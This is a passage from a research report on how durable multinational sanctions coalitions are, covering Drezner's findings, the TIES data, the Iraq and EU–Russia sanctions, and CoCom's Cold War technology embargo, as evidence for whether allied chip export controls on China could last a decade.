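Drezner used Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's dataset of sanctions from 1914 to 1990. Of the 110 cases in the main test, 61 had no cooperation and ten had a lot. An international organisation backed the sanctions in 24 cases.

The two bargaining explanations did badly. Coalitions were no more common in territorial disputes or between hostile states, and appeals to sovereignty did not make sanctions last longer. Drezner then estimated how cooperation and organisational backing affect the size of the target's concessions:

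concession score = −0.594 *C* − 1.396 *I* + 0.915 (*C* × *I*) + control variables

*C* runs from 1 for no cooperation to 4 for significant cooperation, and *I* is 1 if an organisation backed the sanctions and 0 if not. Without an organisation, going from no cooperation to significant cooperation lowers the score by about 1.8. With an organisation, a coalition with significant cooperation scores about 0.5 higher than a lone sender without one. The second figure is less certain because it depends on the −1.396 coefficient, which is not statistically significant. The evidence that informal coalitions do harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that organised ones help.

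Drezner concluded that governments were defecting, although smuggling by private firms could in principle explain the same result. If firms had been evading the sanctions, bigger informal coalitions would not have hurt the target more. Yet the damage rose from about 1% of the target's national product with no cooperation to over 3% with significant cooperation, whether or not an organisation was involved.

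This is an inference by elimination, because the test measures concessions, not how many members left or when. To test the bargaining explanations, Drezner ran a separate regression on how long sanctions lasted and found no significant effect of either cooperation or organisational backing. That result is more directly relevant to how long coalitions hold than the main result, but it isn't decisive either, since sanctions that succeed quickly also end early. The study gives good reason to think that targets discount informal coalitions, but much weaker evidence that organisations make coalitions last.

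### Why later studies reached a different verdict

*Multilateral Sanctions and Foreign Policy Success* (Miers and Morgan, 2002) offers another explanation for the same puzzle. It uses a spatial model, in which each state's preferred outcome is a point and each issue in dispute adds a dimension. According to Walentek, the model predicts that a coalition with a single demand should do better than a lone sender, but a coalition with several demands should do so only if an organisation enforces them. The reasoning draws on the chaos theorem from voting theory, under which a group deciding several issues at once will usually contain a majority that prefers a different package to the one proposed. A target could therefore offer a package that splits the senders. In a simple test, Miers and Morgan found the historical record consistent with their main prediction.

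The general verdict changed with a larger dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES). *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (Bapat and Morgan 2009) used its first version, with 888 cases from 1971 to 2000, and found that multilateral sanctions worked more often than unilateral ones. According to Walentek, the advantage was clearest on security issues, and the results also supported the spatial model. But Walentek warns that few of the multilateral cases involved several issues, so a handful of coding errors could have produced that part of the finding.

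Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, extended the data to 1,412 cases. Counting only cases in which the target gave in at least partly, multilateral sanctions succeeded 51% of the time and unilateral ones 31%. The two datasets contain rather different things:

| | Hufbauer data | TIES, 2014 version |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1914–1990, as Drezner used them | 1945–2005 |
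| Cases | 110 in Drezner's main test | 1,412 |
| Kind of case | Mostly prominent disputes | Prominent and obscure, 48% of them purely about trade |
| Threats that senders never carried out | Mostly left out | 567 |
| United States as main sender | About 60% | About 48% |
| Average length | 6.4 years | 2.4 years, for cases with a known end |

Threats probably matter a lot. If large coalitions frighten targets more, targets will often give in before sanctions begin, and a dataset of imposed sanctions will contain mainly the coalitions that faced stubborn targets. If negotiated settlements count as successes, 45% of the successes in TIES came at the threat stage.

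The period also matters. Drezner's data end in 1990, and Morgan and colleagues find that both multilateral sanctions and sanctions through institutions became more common after the Cold War. If more of the later coalitions were backed by an organisation, multilateral sanctions could do better on average even if Drezner were right about informal coalitions. The comparison of 51% with 31% can't settle this, because it doesn't separate organisation-backed coalitions from informal ones or control for anything else.

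The two camps mostly agree about organisations. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) reran the analysis under many statistical specifications to see which results survived. Only the involvement of an international institution and severe costs to the target predicted success at every stage.

Even so, some of the effect attributed to institutions may come from agreement that already existed. Governments can usually obtain a mandate only when most members already want the sanctions, and those members would probably have stayed in the coalition longer even without a mandate. Walentek found that states were more likely to impose sanctions together if they had spent years in the organisation coordinating the sanctions and had kept to earlier ones. That result concerns who joins rather than how long they stay, and it too could partly reflect states with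 similar interests joining the same organisations.

The type of organisation may also matter. In their joint work, Bryan Early and Robert Spice expected small bodies such as the European Union to secure their members' cooperation far better than the United Nations (Early, *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success of Economic Sanctions*, Cato Unbound, 2014).

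### How long sanctions last

Most sanctions are short. Among the TIES cases with a known end, 49% ended within a year, 75% within 2.7 years and 95% within 8.9 years. Between 2.7 and 8.9 years, about 23% of the remaining sanctions ended each year. A ten-year strategy needs that rate to be no higher than about 1%.

The comparison overstates how fragile the chip coalition is. The figures leave out cases that were still running, some of them very old, and include trade disputes, threats that were never carried out, and sanctions that ended because the target gave in. The risk that senders give up should be lower than 23%, though these numbers don't show by how much.

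The yearly rate also drops as sanctions age, from about half in the first year to less than a quarter later on. This may be because sanctions get easier to maintain once officials and firms have adapted to them, or because the weakest cases end first and leave those that were more durable from the start. Either way, the fact that chip controls have lasted four years is a mildly encouraging sign that they will continue.

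*International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2023) presents a newer dataset that leaves out threatened sanctions and relies on official documents instead of press reports. It covers 399 sanctions by the United States, the European Union, the United Nations and regional organisations. Senders had lifted more than 73% of them by 2018. The Western arms embargoes on China, which have lasted for decades, were among those still in place. They deny military goods to the same target as the chip controls, so they are a more encouraging precedent than the average trade dispute.

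Official documents don't always show when sanctions end in practice, however. *How Do International Sanctions End?* (Grauvogel and Attia, 2020) describes some sanctions that lapse long before anyone repeals them, and others that are eased and tightened several times. If a Dutch or Japanese ministry quietly began approving more licences, the holding time would end while the control was still in force on paper.

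### Who gives up, and when

Only about 30% of imposed sanctions end with the target fully or partly meeting the sender's goals, according to a review by Grauvogel and Attia, so senders often have to decide whether to keep sanctions that aren't working. Grauvogel and Attia note that a government has a reason to continue if it has spent a lot on sanctions or promised its voters to see them through. But they also describe sanctions fatigue, a declining willingness to bear the costs, which the coalitions against Iraq and Russia both had to deal with.

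*Political Institutions, Coercive Diplomacy, and the Duration of Economic Sanctions* (McGillivray and Stam, 2004) examined 47 sanctions events and found that a change of leader in a non-democracy strongly shortened sanctions, whether that country was the sender or the target. A change of leader in a democracy made no difference. All the main chip suppliers are democracies, so if the same holds for chip controls, elections in those countries should not shorten them.

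Earlier research had mostly treated all endings of sanctions alike. Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest (2020), in *The termination of international sanctions*, separated cases in which the target complied from cases in which the sender capitulated. They used a competing-risks model, which estimates the chance of each ending while the other is also possible. Targets were more likely to comply when their economies were weak and their politics volatile. Senders were more likely to capitulate after a change of leader or when they were politically aligned with the target.

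Both studies could be right. If a new democratic leader is more likely to drop sanctions but less likely to win concessions, a model that combines the two endings could show no effect. With only 47 events, McGillivray and Stam could also have missed a moderate effect. The later study is the better guide for chip controls, because the ending that matters there is the sender dropping its sanctions. It suggests that an election in any important supplier state raises the risk that the state will drop its controls, and more so if the winner wants a warmer relationship with China.

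Hostility between sender and target, by contrast, seems to prolong sanctions. In Drezner's regression on the duration of sanctions, they lasted significantly longer the worse the two states' earlier relations had been. On that basis, Washington should keep its controls longest, and allies with friendlier ties to Beijing are more likely to drop out.

But the leading state can also be the one that loosens sanctions. *The Growing Transatlantic Sanctions Divide* (Peez, 2026) reports that coordination between the United States and the European Union has become much rarer under the second Trump administration. In May 2026, Washington temporarily waived restrictions on buying Russian oil, which frustrated European governments. The paper is a policy brief with no new statistical test, but it describes a problem that most older research doesn't emphasise, since that research tends to assume a committed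 leader and wavering followers.

### What changes when the aim is denial

TIES defines sanctions as an attempt to make a country change its policies. Denial of strategic materials is one of its fifteen issue categories, so it contains some relevant cases, but the coders judged those by whether the target conceded. If a coalition kept a technology from its target for twenty years but obtained no concession, they would code the case as a stalemate. The success rates above therefore don't measure how often denial works.

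Peez distinguishes sanctions that coerce a target from those that constrain it by limiting what it can do, and considers the record on constraining better but harder to see. Peksen (2019) finds that sanctions weaken a target's military less often than they achieve modest aims such as freeing a prisoner. These judgements may differ mostly because they apply different standards, since sanctions can leave an army weaker than it would otherwise have been but still stronger than the countries imposing them wanted.

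Much of Drezner's reasoning about backsliding applies to chip controls. ASML and Tokyo Electron lose sales to China whatever the purpose of the controls, and each government's willingness to refuse sales depends on what the others do. The chip coalition also has no organisation of its own, and Drezner considers such coalitions fragile.

Drezner's preference for a lone sender over an informal coalition does not apply when the aim is to deny technology rather than to coerce. A coercive coalition that everyone expects to break is nearly useless from the start because the target can wait it out, whereas a denial coalition that breaks after four years has still delayed the target for some of that time. A lone sender can deny very little if other suppliers can replace what it withholds, as Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could when American equipment was cut off in 2022, so in that situation even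 a coalition that is likely to break is better than none.

One country's defection is also more likely to lead to others when several countries make the product. Argentina could undo much of the grain embargo because one country's wheat is about as good as another's. If Japan began selling more etching tools, American firms would lose customers for good and would press Washington to let them compete. But Japan cannot replace ASML's EUV machines, so its defection would weaken the case for the EUV ban much less.

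The largest difference is that China can't end the controls by conceding something. A coercive coalition only has to last until the target gives in. If its members had a 5% chance each year of giving up and the target had a 15% chance of complying, about 22% of such coalitions would give up within ten years, because most of the others would already have succeeded. If the target had no way to comply, the same 5% yearly chance would lead about 40% to give up. The rates at which past coercive coalitions gave up therefore understate how often a denial coalition would do so over the same period.

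Attia and Grauvogel, however, find that sanctions tend to be shorter when the conditions for lifting them are clearly stated, and longer when senders invest in monitoring. Chip controls have no such conditions and require a good deal of monitoring, so this pattern suggests they should last. But a government that never intends to lift a sanction has little reason to state what would end it, so the missing conditions may be a sign of resolve more than a cause of it. The allies also did not all start with the same resolve.

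### Selection and the shortage of comparable cases

The statistics cover only coalitions that formed. When potential members were too reluctant, often no coalition formed, so the average coalition in the data probably has fairly willing members. Washington had to approach the Netherlands and Japan because of what their firms make, however reluctant they were, which would make the chip coalition more fragile than average. Its small size should make it more stable, since Drezner expects members of larger coalitions to be more tempted to defect and their cheating to be harder to spot.

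The best remedy would be to study technology-denial coalitions separately, but there are very few of them. Besides the arms embargoes on China, the main precedent is CoCom, the committee through which Western states restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Even if there were five closely comparable coalitions and all five had lasted ten years, the data would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a chance of failure as high as 45% over a decade. That is a yearly risk of nearly 6%, about six times the maximum acceptable for a ten-year strategy.

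## Sanctions fatigue in the coalitions against Iraq and Russia

Diplomats and commentators often say that coalitions become less willing to maintain sanctions over time. Duration statistics can't test this well, because they record when sanctions end but only roughly why, so this section looks more closely at two long-lived coalitions. The United Nations embargo on Iraq lasted from 1990 to 2003 and lost much of its support during that time. The European Union's sanctions on Russia began in 2014, and governments have never let them lapse.

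### What would count as fatigue

People use "sanctions fatigue" to mean at least six different developments, most of which can also happen for reasons unrelated to the passage of time.

| Development | What it would look like | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Rising domestic cost | Firms and consumers lose more each year | A price shock or retaliation by the target |
| Falling public support | Polls decline steadily | A new crisis takes voters' attention |
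| Doubt that the measures work | Officials stop expecting results | They really don't work |
| Humanitarian objections | Critics focus on civilians in the target country | The harm gets worse, or better known |
| Growing evasion | More smuggling, fewer prosecutions | Smugglers get better at it |
| Change of government | A new leader drops the policy | Voters chose that leader for other reasons |

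A government may have good reason to drop sanctions if it learns that they don't work. To show fatigue, we would need to see governments' support for the sanctions fall while the costs, the threat and the evidence about effectiveness stayed roughly the same. A government that has changed its mind will also usually say so and propose a replacement, whereas a fatigued one is more likely to keep the sanctions in law but stop enforcing them. If support recovers when the target does something new and alarming, fatigue was probably not the main reason it fell.

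By these standards, some famous collapses don't count. The League of Nations dropped its sanctions on Italy in July 1936, after about eight months. Iacoviello's *International Economic Sanctions* describes how the coalition lost its resolve and gave up enforcement, but Italian troops had captured the Ethiopian capital two months before the sanctions ended, and the sanctions had plainly failed.

### Iraq, 1990–2003

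Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq by 13 votes to none, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. Iraq depended on oil for almost all its export income. The embargo and the war that followed cut its oil production from around 3 million barrels a day to less than half a million in 1991.

After the war, the Council tied the end of the oil embargo to Iraq's disarmament and set no expiry date. Lifting the embargo required a new resolution, which any of the five permanent members could veto, so the United States and Britain could keep it in force even if every other member wanted to end it.

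Humanitarian objections came early, and in April 1995 the Council offered Iraq the oil-for-food programme, which let it sell oil if the money went into a UN account that paid mainly for food, medicine and war reparations. Iraq exported the first oil under the programme in December 1996. The Council initially allowed $2 billion of sales every six months, raised this to about $5.3 billion in 1998 and removed the limit in December 1999. By 2003, Iraq had sold about $64 billion of oil through the programme.

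This didn't end the objections. Two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian work in Iraq resigned in protest, in 1998 and 2000. A 1999 UNICEF survey led to the widely repeated claim that the sanctions had killed half a million children. Later surveys found no such rise in child deaths, and the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that Iraq's government had manipulated the original data. Iraqis did suffer severe hardship, but the political damage to the sanctions came from a figure that was probably false and that nobody could disprove at the time.

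France and Russia moved away from the American position during the 1990s. In January 1999, France proposed replacing the oil embargo with long-term weapons monitoring. Its foreign minister later called the sanctions cruel, ineffective and dangerous. The French proposal looks like a considered change of policy, since it offered an alternative to the embargo. But both countries also had money at stake. Their oil companies wanted to develop Iraqi fields, Iraq owed Russia billions of dollars, and Baghdad steered contracts towards friendly members of the Council. Russian companies bought nearly a third of the oil sold under the programme.

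American policy made the split worse. In 1997, the Clinton administration said it would not support lifting sanctions even if Iraq met its disarmament obligations, which gave other governments reason to question the purpose of the embargo. According to an analysis from Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, Baghdad tried to reset relations at several points in the decade, but Washington could not reciprocate, and its position increasingly isolated it from its allies.

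Evasion grew as well. The UN inquiry led by Paul Volcker estimated that Iraq earned about $11 billion by smuggling oil outside the programme and another $1.8 billion from kickbacks and surcharges within it. The pipeline to Syria, which reopened in late 2000, is better evidence that the coalition was tiring than Iraq's oil sales to Jordan, since by then few governments were willing to do much about the pipeline. Jordan had openly imported Iraqi oil since the early 1990s, and Washington tolerated it because Jordan was a friendly country with few other sources of oil.

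In 2001, the United States and Britain tried to rescue the policy with "smart sanctions". Iraq would be free to import civilian goods, and the Council would check only items with possible military uses. Russia threatened a veto that summer. In May 2002, the Council unanimously agreed on a list of goods that needed review and let nearly everything else through. It ended the civilian sanctions in May 2003, after the American-led invasion and almost 13 years after imposing them.

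Fatigue was therefore only one of several reasons that support for the Iraq embargo weakened. The threat seemed smaller after inspectors had destroyed much of Iraq's arsenal, the embargo's harm seemed larger, and some coalition members stood to profit from a change in policy. Given these reasons, a government might well have wanted to end the embargo in 1999 even if it had been in place for only a year.

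The narrower aim of denying Iraq weapons succeeded. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme. Inspections and air strikes contributed alongside sanctions. The coalition became much less united on trade in general but continued to agree that Iraq should not have arms, and even the narrowed embargo of 2002 kept the military controls.

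### The EU and Russia, 2014–2026

The EU introduced economic sanctions on Russia on 31 July 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea and backed separatists in eastern Ukraine. It expanded them greatly after the full-scale invasion of February 2022. Until this year, they expired every six months unless every member state agreed to renew them, so a single government could end them by withholding its consent.

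This rule is very demanding, yet governments renewed the sanctions under it more than twenty times in a row. With 27 or 28 members, they had nearly 600 opportunities to veto a renewal. If each opportunity had independently carried a 1% chance of a veto, the chance of no veto would have been about 0.3%. But the decisions were not independent. A government that threatened a veto could often win concessions for dropping the threat, while one that carried it out would have lost that bargaining power and angered the other members.

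#### Costs and public support

The costs rose sharply in 2022 and then fell. European gas prices briefly passed €300 per megawatt-hour that August, more than ten times their usual pre-crisis level, largely because Russia had cut deliveries. By 2024 they averaged about €35. European countries had found other suppliers, built liquefied gas terminals and used less gas, and EU imports of goods from Russia had fallen by more than 80%. Once a country has paid to replace Russian energy, continuing the sanctions costs it less. Good Authority had expected the coalition to weaken partly because countries would want that energy back.

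Public support slipped and then levelled off. In the EU's Eurobarometer surveys, about 80% of respondents backed economic sanctions on Russia in spring 2022, about 72% in 2023 and a little over 70% in spring 2025. If support wore down with time alone, it should have kept falling. Support was lower in Slovakia, Bulgaria and Greece, which have each held up new sanctions at some point.

#### Vetoes and exemptions

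Most of the bargaining has been over new sanctions, which the EU adopts in packages. It agreed nine packages in 2022, three in each of the next two years, four in 2025 and two so far in 2026. The pace slowed partly because the EU had fewer obvious targets left after banning imports such as Russian coal.

Members that stood to lose from a sanction regularly won exemptions. When the EU banned most Russian oil in June 2022, it exempted oil arriving by pipeline, mainly to benefit Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia. Belgium has a large diamond trade, and the EU did not ban Russian diamonds until the start of 2024. Hungary threatened to block the renewal of sanctions due in January 2025 and gave way after the European Commission offered assurances about energy supplies.

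Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, was the most persistent objector. In March 2026, only 25 of the 27 EU leaders supported a summit text on Ukraine, according to a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). After Orbán lost office, all 27 leaders agreed in June on a text about Ukraine for the first time since March 2025 (Drachenberg, Papunen and Zamponi, 2026, *Outcome of the European Council meeting, 18‑19 June 2026*). Hungary's change of government strengthened the coalition within the EU, after Donald Trump's return to the US presidency had weakened the wider coalition.

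But Orbán's departure also exposed other reluctant governments. In June, the German broadcaster ntv reported that Bulgaria was blocking the next package (*EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate*, 2026). By July, Greece, Austria and others were blocking it too, and the Greek news site Enikos wrote that European capitals had lost Orbán as their alibi (*ΕΕ*, 2026). If so, some governments had opposed earlier measures quietly because they could count on Hungary to oppose them openly, and the number of public vetoes understates how many members had doubts.

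Their objections were mostly about particular industries. Greece held out over Russian liquefied gas, according to *Страны ЕС согласовали 21-й пакет санкций против России* (Радио Свобода, RFE/RL's Russian service). *EU's 'Swiss Cheese' Russian Sanctions Package Exposes Persistent Divisions* (Jozwiak) also lists disputes over Russian fish, travel visas and the price cap on Russian oil. *Chaotic sanctions negotiations expose cracks in EU front versus Russia* (Liboreiro and Bertuzzi, 2026) calls the final version "significantly watered down".

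Even so, the EU's 21st package banned transactions with 32 more Russian banks, among other measures, according to Hromadske's *EU ambassadors agree on 21st sanctions package against Russia* (2026). On 23 November the Commission proposed a 22nd package, aimed at banks, oil refineries and the "shadow fleet" of tankers that carry Russian oil, according to Euronews' *EU goes after Russia's banks, soldiers and athletes in new sanctions* (2026). Two days later, the EU restricted trade with 15 more organisations linked to Russia's military industry.

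#### Changing the renewal rule

The EU has also made its sanctions harder to end. Its members hold about €210 billion in Russian central bank assets, which the EU froze in 2022. The freeze depended on the six-monthly vote, so one veto could have forced the EU to return the money, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains.

On 12 December 2025, the EU moved its freeze on Russian central bank assets to Article 122 of its founding treaty, an emergency clause that requires only a qualified majority, normally 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. The freeze now has no regular expiry date. Officials said this removed the risk that Hungary or Slovakia would block a renewal, according to NV's *EU freezes Russian central bank assets indefinitely* (2025).

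The new legal basis has its own risks. *From Security to Economics* (2025), an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that the freeze is really foreign policy and that Article 122 doesn't give the EU the power to impose it. If a court agreed, it could strike down the freeze. SIEPS, a Swedish institute for European policy studies, warns that countries strongly opposed to the change might retaliate by blocking other decisions that still need unanimity.

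The EU kept the unanimity requirement for renewing its economic sanctions but doubled the time between renewals from six months to a year. On 25 June 2026, it extended them to 31 July 2027 (EEAS, *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine*, 2026). If the risk of the sanctions lapsing comes mainly at each vote, voting half as often roughly halves the yearly risk. Governments that were simply tired of sanctions would be unlikely to have given up half their chances to end them.

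#### How far the Russian case counts against fatigue

The coalition's members have good reason to doubt that the sanctions work, since Russia is still fighting. But the sanctions are straining Russia's budget, according to the European Commission, whose *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* says that Russia has used up more than two-thirds of the liquid assets in its sovereign wealth fund. Evasion also continues. Member states reported a sharp rise in vehicle exports to third countries, and these vehicles may be reaching Russia, according to eucrim's *EU Reactions to Russian War against Ukraine*. EUbusiness' *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) reports that the EU responded in that package by using its "anti-circumvention" tool for the first time. This suggests that the coalition is not tiring, since a tiring one would more likely have ignored the evasion.

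So nearly all the developments in the table have occurred to some degree, and the sanctions have grown anyway. The most likely reason is that the war has continued. Russian missile strikes on Ukrainian cities renew the original case for sanctions, and several EU members fear that Russia could attack them next. The weaker sanctions of 2014 to 2022 survived without fighting on this scale, but they also cost the coalition much less.

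Twelve years without a lapse is weak evidence that a coalition could sustain a ten-year AI strategy. A coalition with a 5.6% yearly risk of collapse, which is far too high for such a strategy, would still last twelve years about half the time.

### What this implies for chip controls

The Iraq and Russia cases differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but renewal rules, visible harm and the persistence of the threat all seem to have mattered.

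Chip controls resemble the Iraq embargo more than the EU's original sanctions on Russia in that they usually don't need regular renewal. An American, Dutch or Japanese export rule generally stays in force until that country's government changes it, so a distracted or divided government leaves the controls in place. However, the supplier countries have no legal duty to keep their controls, whereas UN members had to apply the embargo until the Security Council lifted it.

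Chip controls don't cause hunger, so a humanitarian campaign like the one against the Iraq sanctions is unlikely. Most voters in the supplier countries don't notice the economic cost either, so falling public support is less of a danger than it was during Europe's energy crisis.

The cost of chip controls falls on a few firms that know exactly what they are losing. The EU's disputes over gas shipping, fish and diamonds in its Russia sanctions are a better guide to how such firms might affect the controls than its opinion polls. Small groups with a lot at stake won exemptions even when large majorities supported sanctions overall. The EU could tolerate these exemptions because it was restricting hundreds of things at once, and it could let Hungary have pipeline oil and still ban most of the rest. Controls on a chokepoint leave much less room for compromise. If the Netherlands exempted ASML's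 immersion DUV machines, almost nothing would remain of the Dutch contribution to controls on that technology.

The chip controls differ most from the Russia sanctions in the threat they address. Europeans can see what Russia is doing to Ukraine, while the danger from Chinese AI is mostly a forecast, and the supplier states disagree about how serious it is. European leaders do increasingly see China as an economic threat. Drachenberg and colleagues report that the EU's trade deficit with China reached a record €360 billion in 2025, and that even Germany, long reluctant to restrict trade with China, now says the EU must protect itself. But these leaders also fear retaliation, and their countries depend on Chinese raw materials. Their economic grievance is also about cheap imports, which a government could address with tariffs while selling China as many chipmaking machines as before.

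The EU has also found it much easier to keep existing sanctions than to add new ones. Members renewed the old sanctions even while they fought over each new package. Chip controls need frequent additions, because Chinese firms find new suppliers and new ways to use older machines. The allies could keep every current rule for a decade, as the EU has done with its sanctions, and the controls could still stop working because the allies couldn't agree on new ones.

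## CoCom and the limits of Cold War technology denial

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was the longest-lived coalition for withholding technology from a rival. The United States and its allies used it from 1950 to 1994 to restrict sales to the Soviet bloc and China. Forty-four years would be long enough for almost any AI safety strategy, but many of CoCom's individual restrictions ended far sooner. The one that most resembles today's chip controls, a stricter embargo on China, collapsed after five years.

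### How CoCom worked

Seven governments agreed on CoCom's framework in November 1949, and by 1953 CoCom had 15 members, including Japan and most of NATO. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, described its operations in detail in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 report. OTA found that CoCom was not based on a treaty and doubted that the founders had ever put their agreement in writing. Members had no legal duty to follow CoCom's decisions, and it had no way to punish those that didn't. West German officials told OTA that turning CoCom into a formal organisation would probably destroy it, because parliaments would have to debate the embargo and some governments, notably the French, would refuse to acknowledge it in public.

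CoCom kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear materials and equipment, and industrial goods with possible military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Nearly all the arguments were about the industrial list. Members agreed not to sell some of these goods at all, to sell others only up to a quota, and to monitor how buyers used the rest.

A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item could have its government ask for an exception. Delegates met weekly in Paris to consider these requests, and a single objection could block a sale. Each government applied the decisions through its own laws and prosecuted its own smugglers. A government could still overrule the committee by invoking its national interest, but a State Department official told OTA that this had happened only about 12 times in 30 years. That figure understates how often governments bypassed the committee, because they more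 often kept awkward cases from reaching it.

At first, the United States could use aid to press its allies to comply with the embargo. Under the Battle Act of 1951, a country that sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc could lose American aid. Washington never carried out this threat, and often approved an exception instead, which gave the president grounds to continue the aid. In 1949, American aid to Western Europe was more than three times as large as the region's trade with Eastern Europe, but by 1955 the trade was larger. Aid may explain why reluctant allies joined CoCom, but it can't explain why they stayed for another 39 years.

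### The China differential

Chinese troops entered the Korean War in 1950, and the allies responded with a stricter embargo on China than on the Soviet Union. A separate China Committee (ChinCom) ran it from 1952. The extra restrictions became known as the China differential. The differential grew in August 1954, a year after the armistice, because CoCom cut its embargo list for the Soviet bloc from 265 items to 170 without making the same cuts for China.

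According to *Anglo-American Tensions over the Chinese Offshore Islands, 1954-1958* (Steele, 1991), which draws on British and American archives, British exporters and members of Parliament wanted to end the differential. It also made little practical sense, because China could buy many of the same goods through the Soviet Union. The CIA estimated that ending it would save China about $35 million in prices and transport. The differential therefore made goods more expensive for China but did much less to deny it technology.

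American leaders had political reasons to keep the differential. China had fought American troops and was threatening islands held by the rival Nationalist government in Taiwan, and many members of Congress were fiercely hostile to it. In November 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked Britain to hold off so that he could use the controls in bargaining with Beijing, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Foreign Ministers Meetings* (1955). British ministers said they would wait until the new year and then act alone. Dulles warned of "a collapse of the entire cooperative structure", and Britain agreed to wait for talks. In January 1956, Britain asked to end the whole differential within a year, according to the CIA's *Summary Report and Recommendations*.

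Exceptions then eroded the embargo, and the differential was already failing in practice by the time Britain left it. In May 1956, the two governments reached a private understanding that the list would stay the same but allies could use the exceptions procedure more. This spared President Eisenhower a public retreat in front of Congress. Dulles had told the National Security Council that the United States should "continue to wink at the exceptions". The British Cabinet approved sales of tractors and, over strong American objections, Land Rovers. Allied exceptions for China rose from $3 million in 1954 to $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956, according to the *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs (Kalijarvi)* (1957).

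At a summit in Bermuda in March 1957, Dulles and the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, linked the differential to the dispute over whether Communist China should hold China's seat at the United Nations. Britain would be more helpful about the seat if Washington gave way on trade, and they agreed to keep the bargain quiet. The United States then offered to free most of the extra items and keep about fifty under embargo. France proposed abolishing the differential entirely but withdrew the idea under intense American pressure. Britain dropped the differential anyway. On 30 May, Lloyd told Parliament that Britain would use the same lists for China as for the Soviet bloc and that he expected most other members to follow (Hansard, 1957), which they did.

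Britain gained less trade than its exporters had hoped. Its exports to China rose from £12 million in 1957 to £27 million in 1958 (Hansard, *Trade with China*), but as late as June 1958 a trade minister told Parliament that exports of formerly embargoed goods had not increased (Hansard 1958). Chinese buyers may also have moved some orders from Japan to Britain. Trade between China and Japan stopped for two years after a Japanese youth damaged a Chinese flag at an exhibition in 1958 (Gong 2025, *Computers for China*). Harold Macmillan, who had become prime minister in January 1957, hadn't expected much trade. He mainly wanted to end a dispute that made his government look as if it took orders from Washington.

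The Defense Department wanted limited sanctions on Britain, but Eisenhower imposed none. He told reporters that "trade, in the long run, cannot be stopped" and that he saw little advantage in the differential. In *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, Macmillan thanked him for helping to keep Congress and the press quiet. The United States kept its own total embargo on China until 1971, so for 14 years American firms gave up a market that allied firms could supply. Some American businesses asked for a review once their competitors could sell more freely, but the historian Huang found that they achieved no concrete change.

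Sanctions fatigue explains only part of this. The war that had justified the differential was over, and British officials had good reasons to think the extra controls did little. Those reasons apply less to chips, because no third country can sell China an EUV machine. But in both cases Washington wanted stricter controls on China than its allies did, and the allies' exporters bore part of the cost. Britain also dropped only the differential and kept applying CoCom's ordinary embargo to China.

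### Survival by shrinking

CoCom lasted partly because its members kept dropping restrictions that they no longer agreed on. It never published its list, but OTA reproduced one set of estimates, which researchers had put together from national lists and private interviews:

| Date | Items on the embargo list |
|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
| July 1958 | 118 |
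| August 1965 | 161 |
| March 1976 | 149 |

The number of entries on the CoCom list is a crude measure of how much it restricted, because one entry can cover a single metal or a whole class of machines. Still, the large cuts came after the Korean War, when European members wanted to limit the list to clearly strategic goods. From the mid-1960s, the list's length changed little, and most of the loosening came through exceptions.

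The value of exceptions members approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, about an elevenfold increase after inflation. They refused only 31 of the 1,087 requests in 1977, although governments had probably filtered out some hopeless cases before submitting them. The United States objected to 30 of the 31 refused requests. But it also made about 40% of that year's requests, largely because American firms led the world in computers, which made up more than half the value of approved exceptions.

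This combination made the allies suspicious of one another. In 1978, President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. He reversed the decision the next year, but the contract eventually went to a French firm. European officials also complained about delays in Washington, which some thought were meant to hold up competitors. American executives believed that European and Japanese firms were evading the rules with their governments' help. OTA found little more than anecdotes to support either side's charges, but thought the suspicion itself weakened support for CoCom.

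Washington had even more trouble when it went beyond what CoCom's members agreed on. In 1962, it wanted to stop sales of wide steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline, and it went through NATO because it expected Britain to block the ban in CoCom. West Germany gave in to American pressure and made its firms cancel signed contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. The pipeline opened about a year late, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe industry.

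CoCom tried a second China differential in the late 1960s, when its members agreed to treat China more strictly on 42 items to slow its nuclear weapons programme. The United States argued in 1968 that China should get no computers of the kinds CoCom controlled, while Japan and Britain wanted to sell them. The United States softened its position when President Nixon began to seek better relations with China. By March 1975, Gong found, members had ended the special treatment for 41 of the items, leaving only computers.

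West German officials warned OTA in 1979 that CoCom might fall apart if it treated China better than the Soviet Union. CoCom gave China easier terms in 1985 and survived.

### Tightening in the 1980s

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, CoCom's members agreed to grant it no more exceptions, a policy that lasted until 1989. *CoCom and American Export Control Policy* (Mastanduno, 1990) notes that American officials generally wanted broader and deeper restrictions than their allies did. The disagreement became very public under President Reagan. In June 1982, Reagan tried to stop a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe by forbidding the European subsidiaries and licensees of American firms to supply it. European governments, including Margaret Thatcher's, told their companies to honour the contracts. Reagan lifted the ban five months later.

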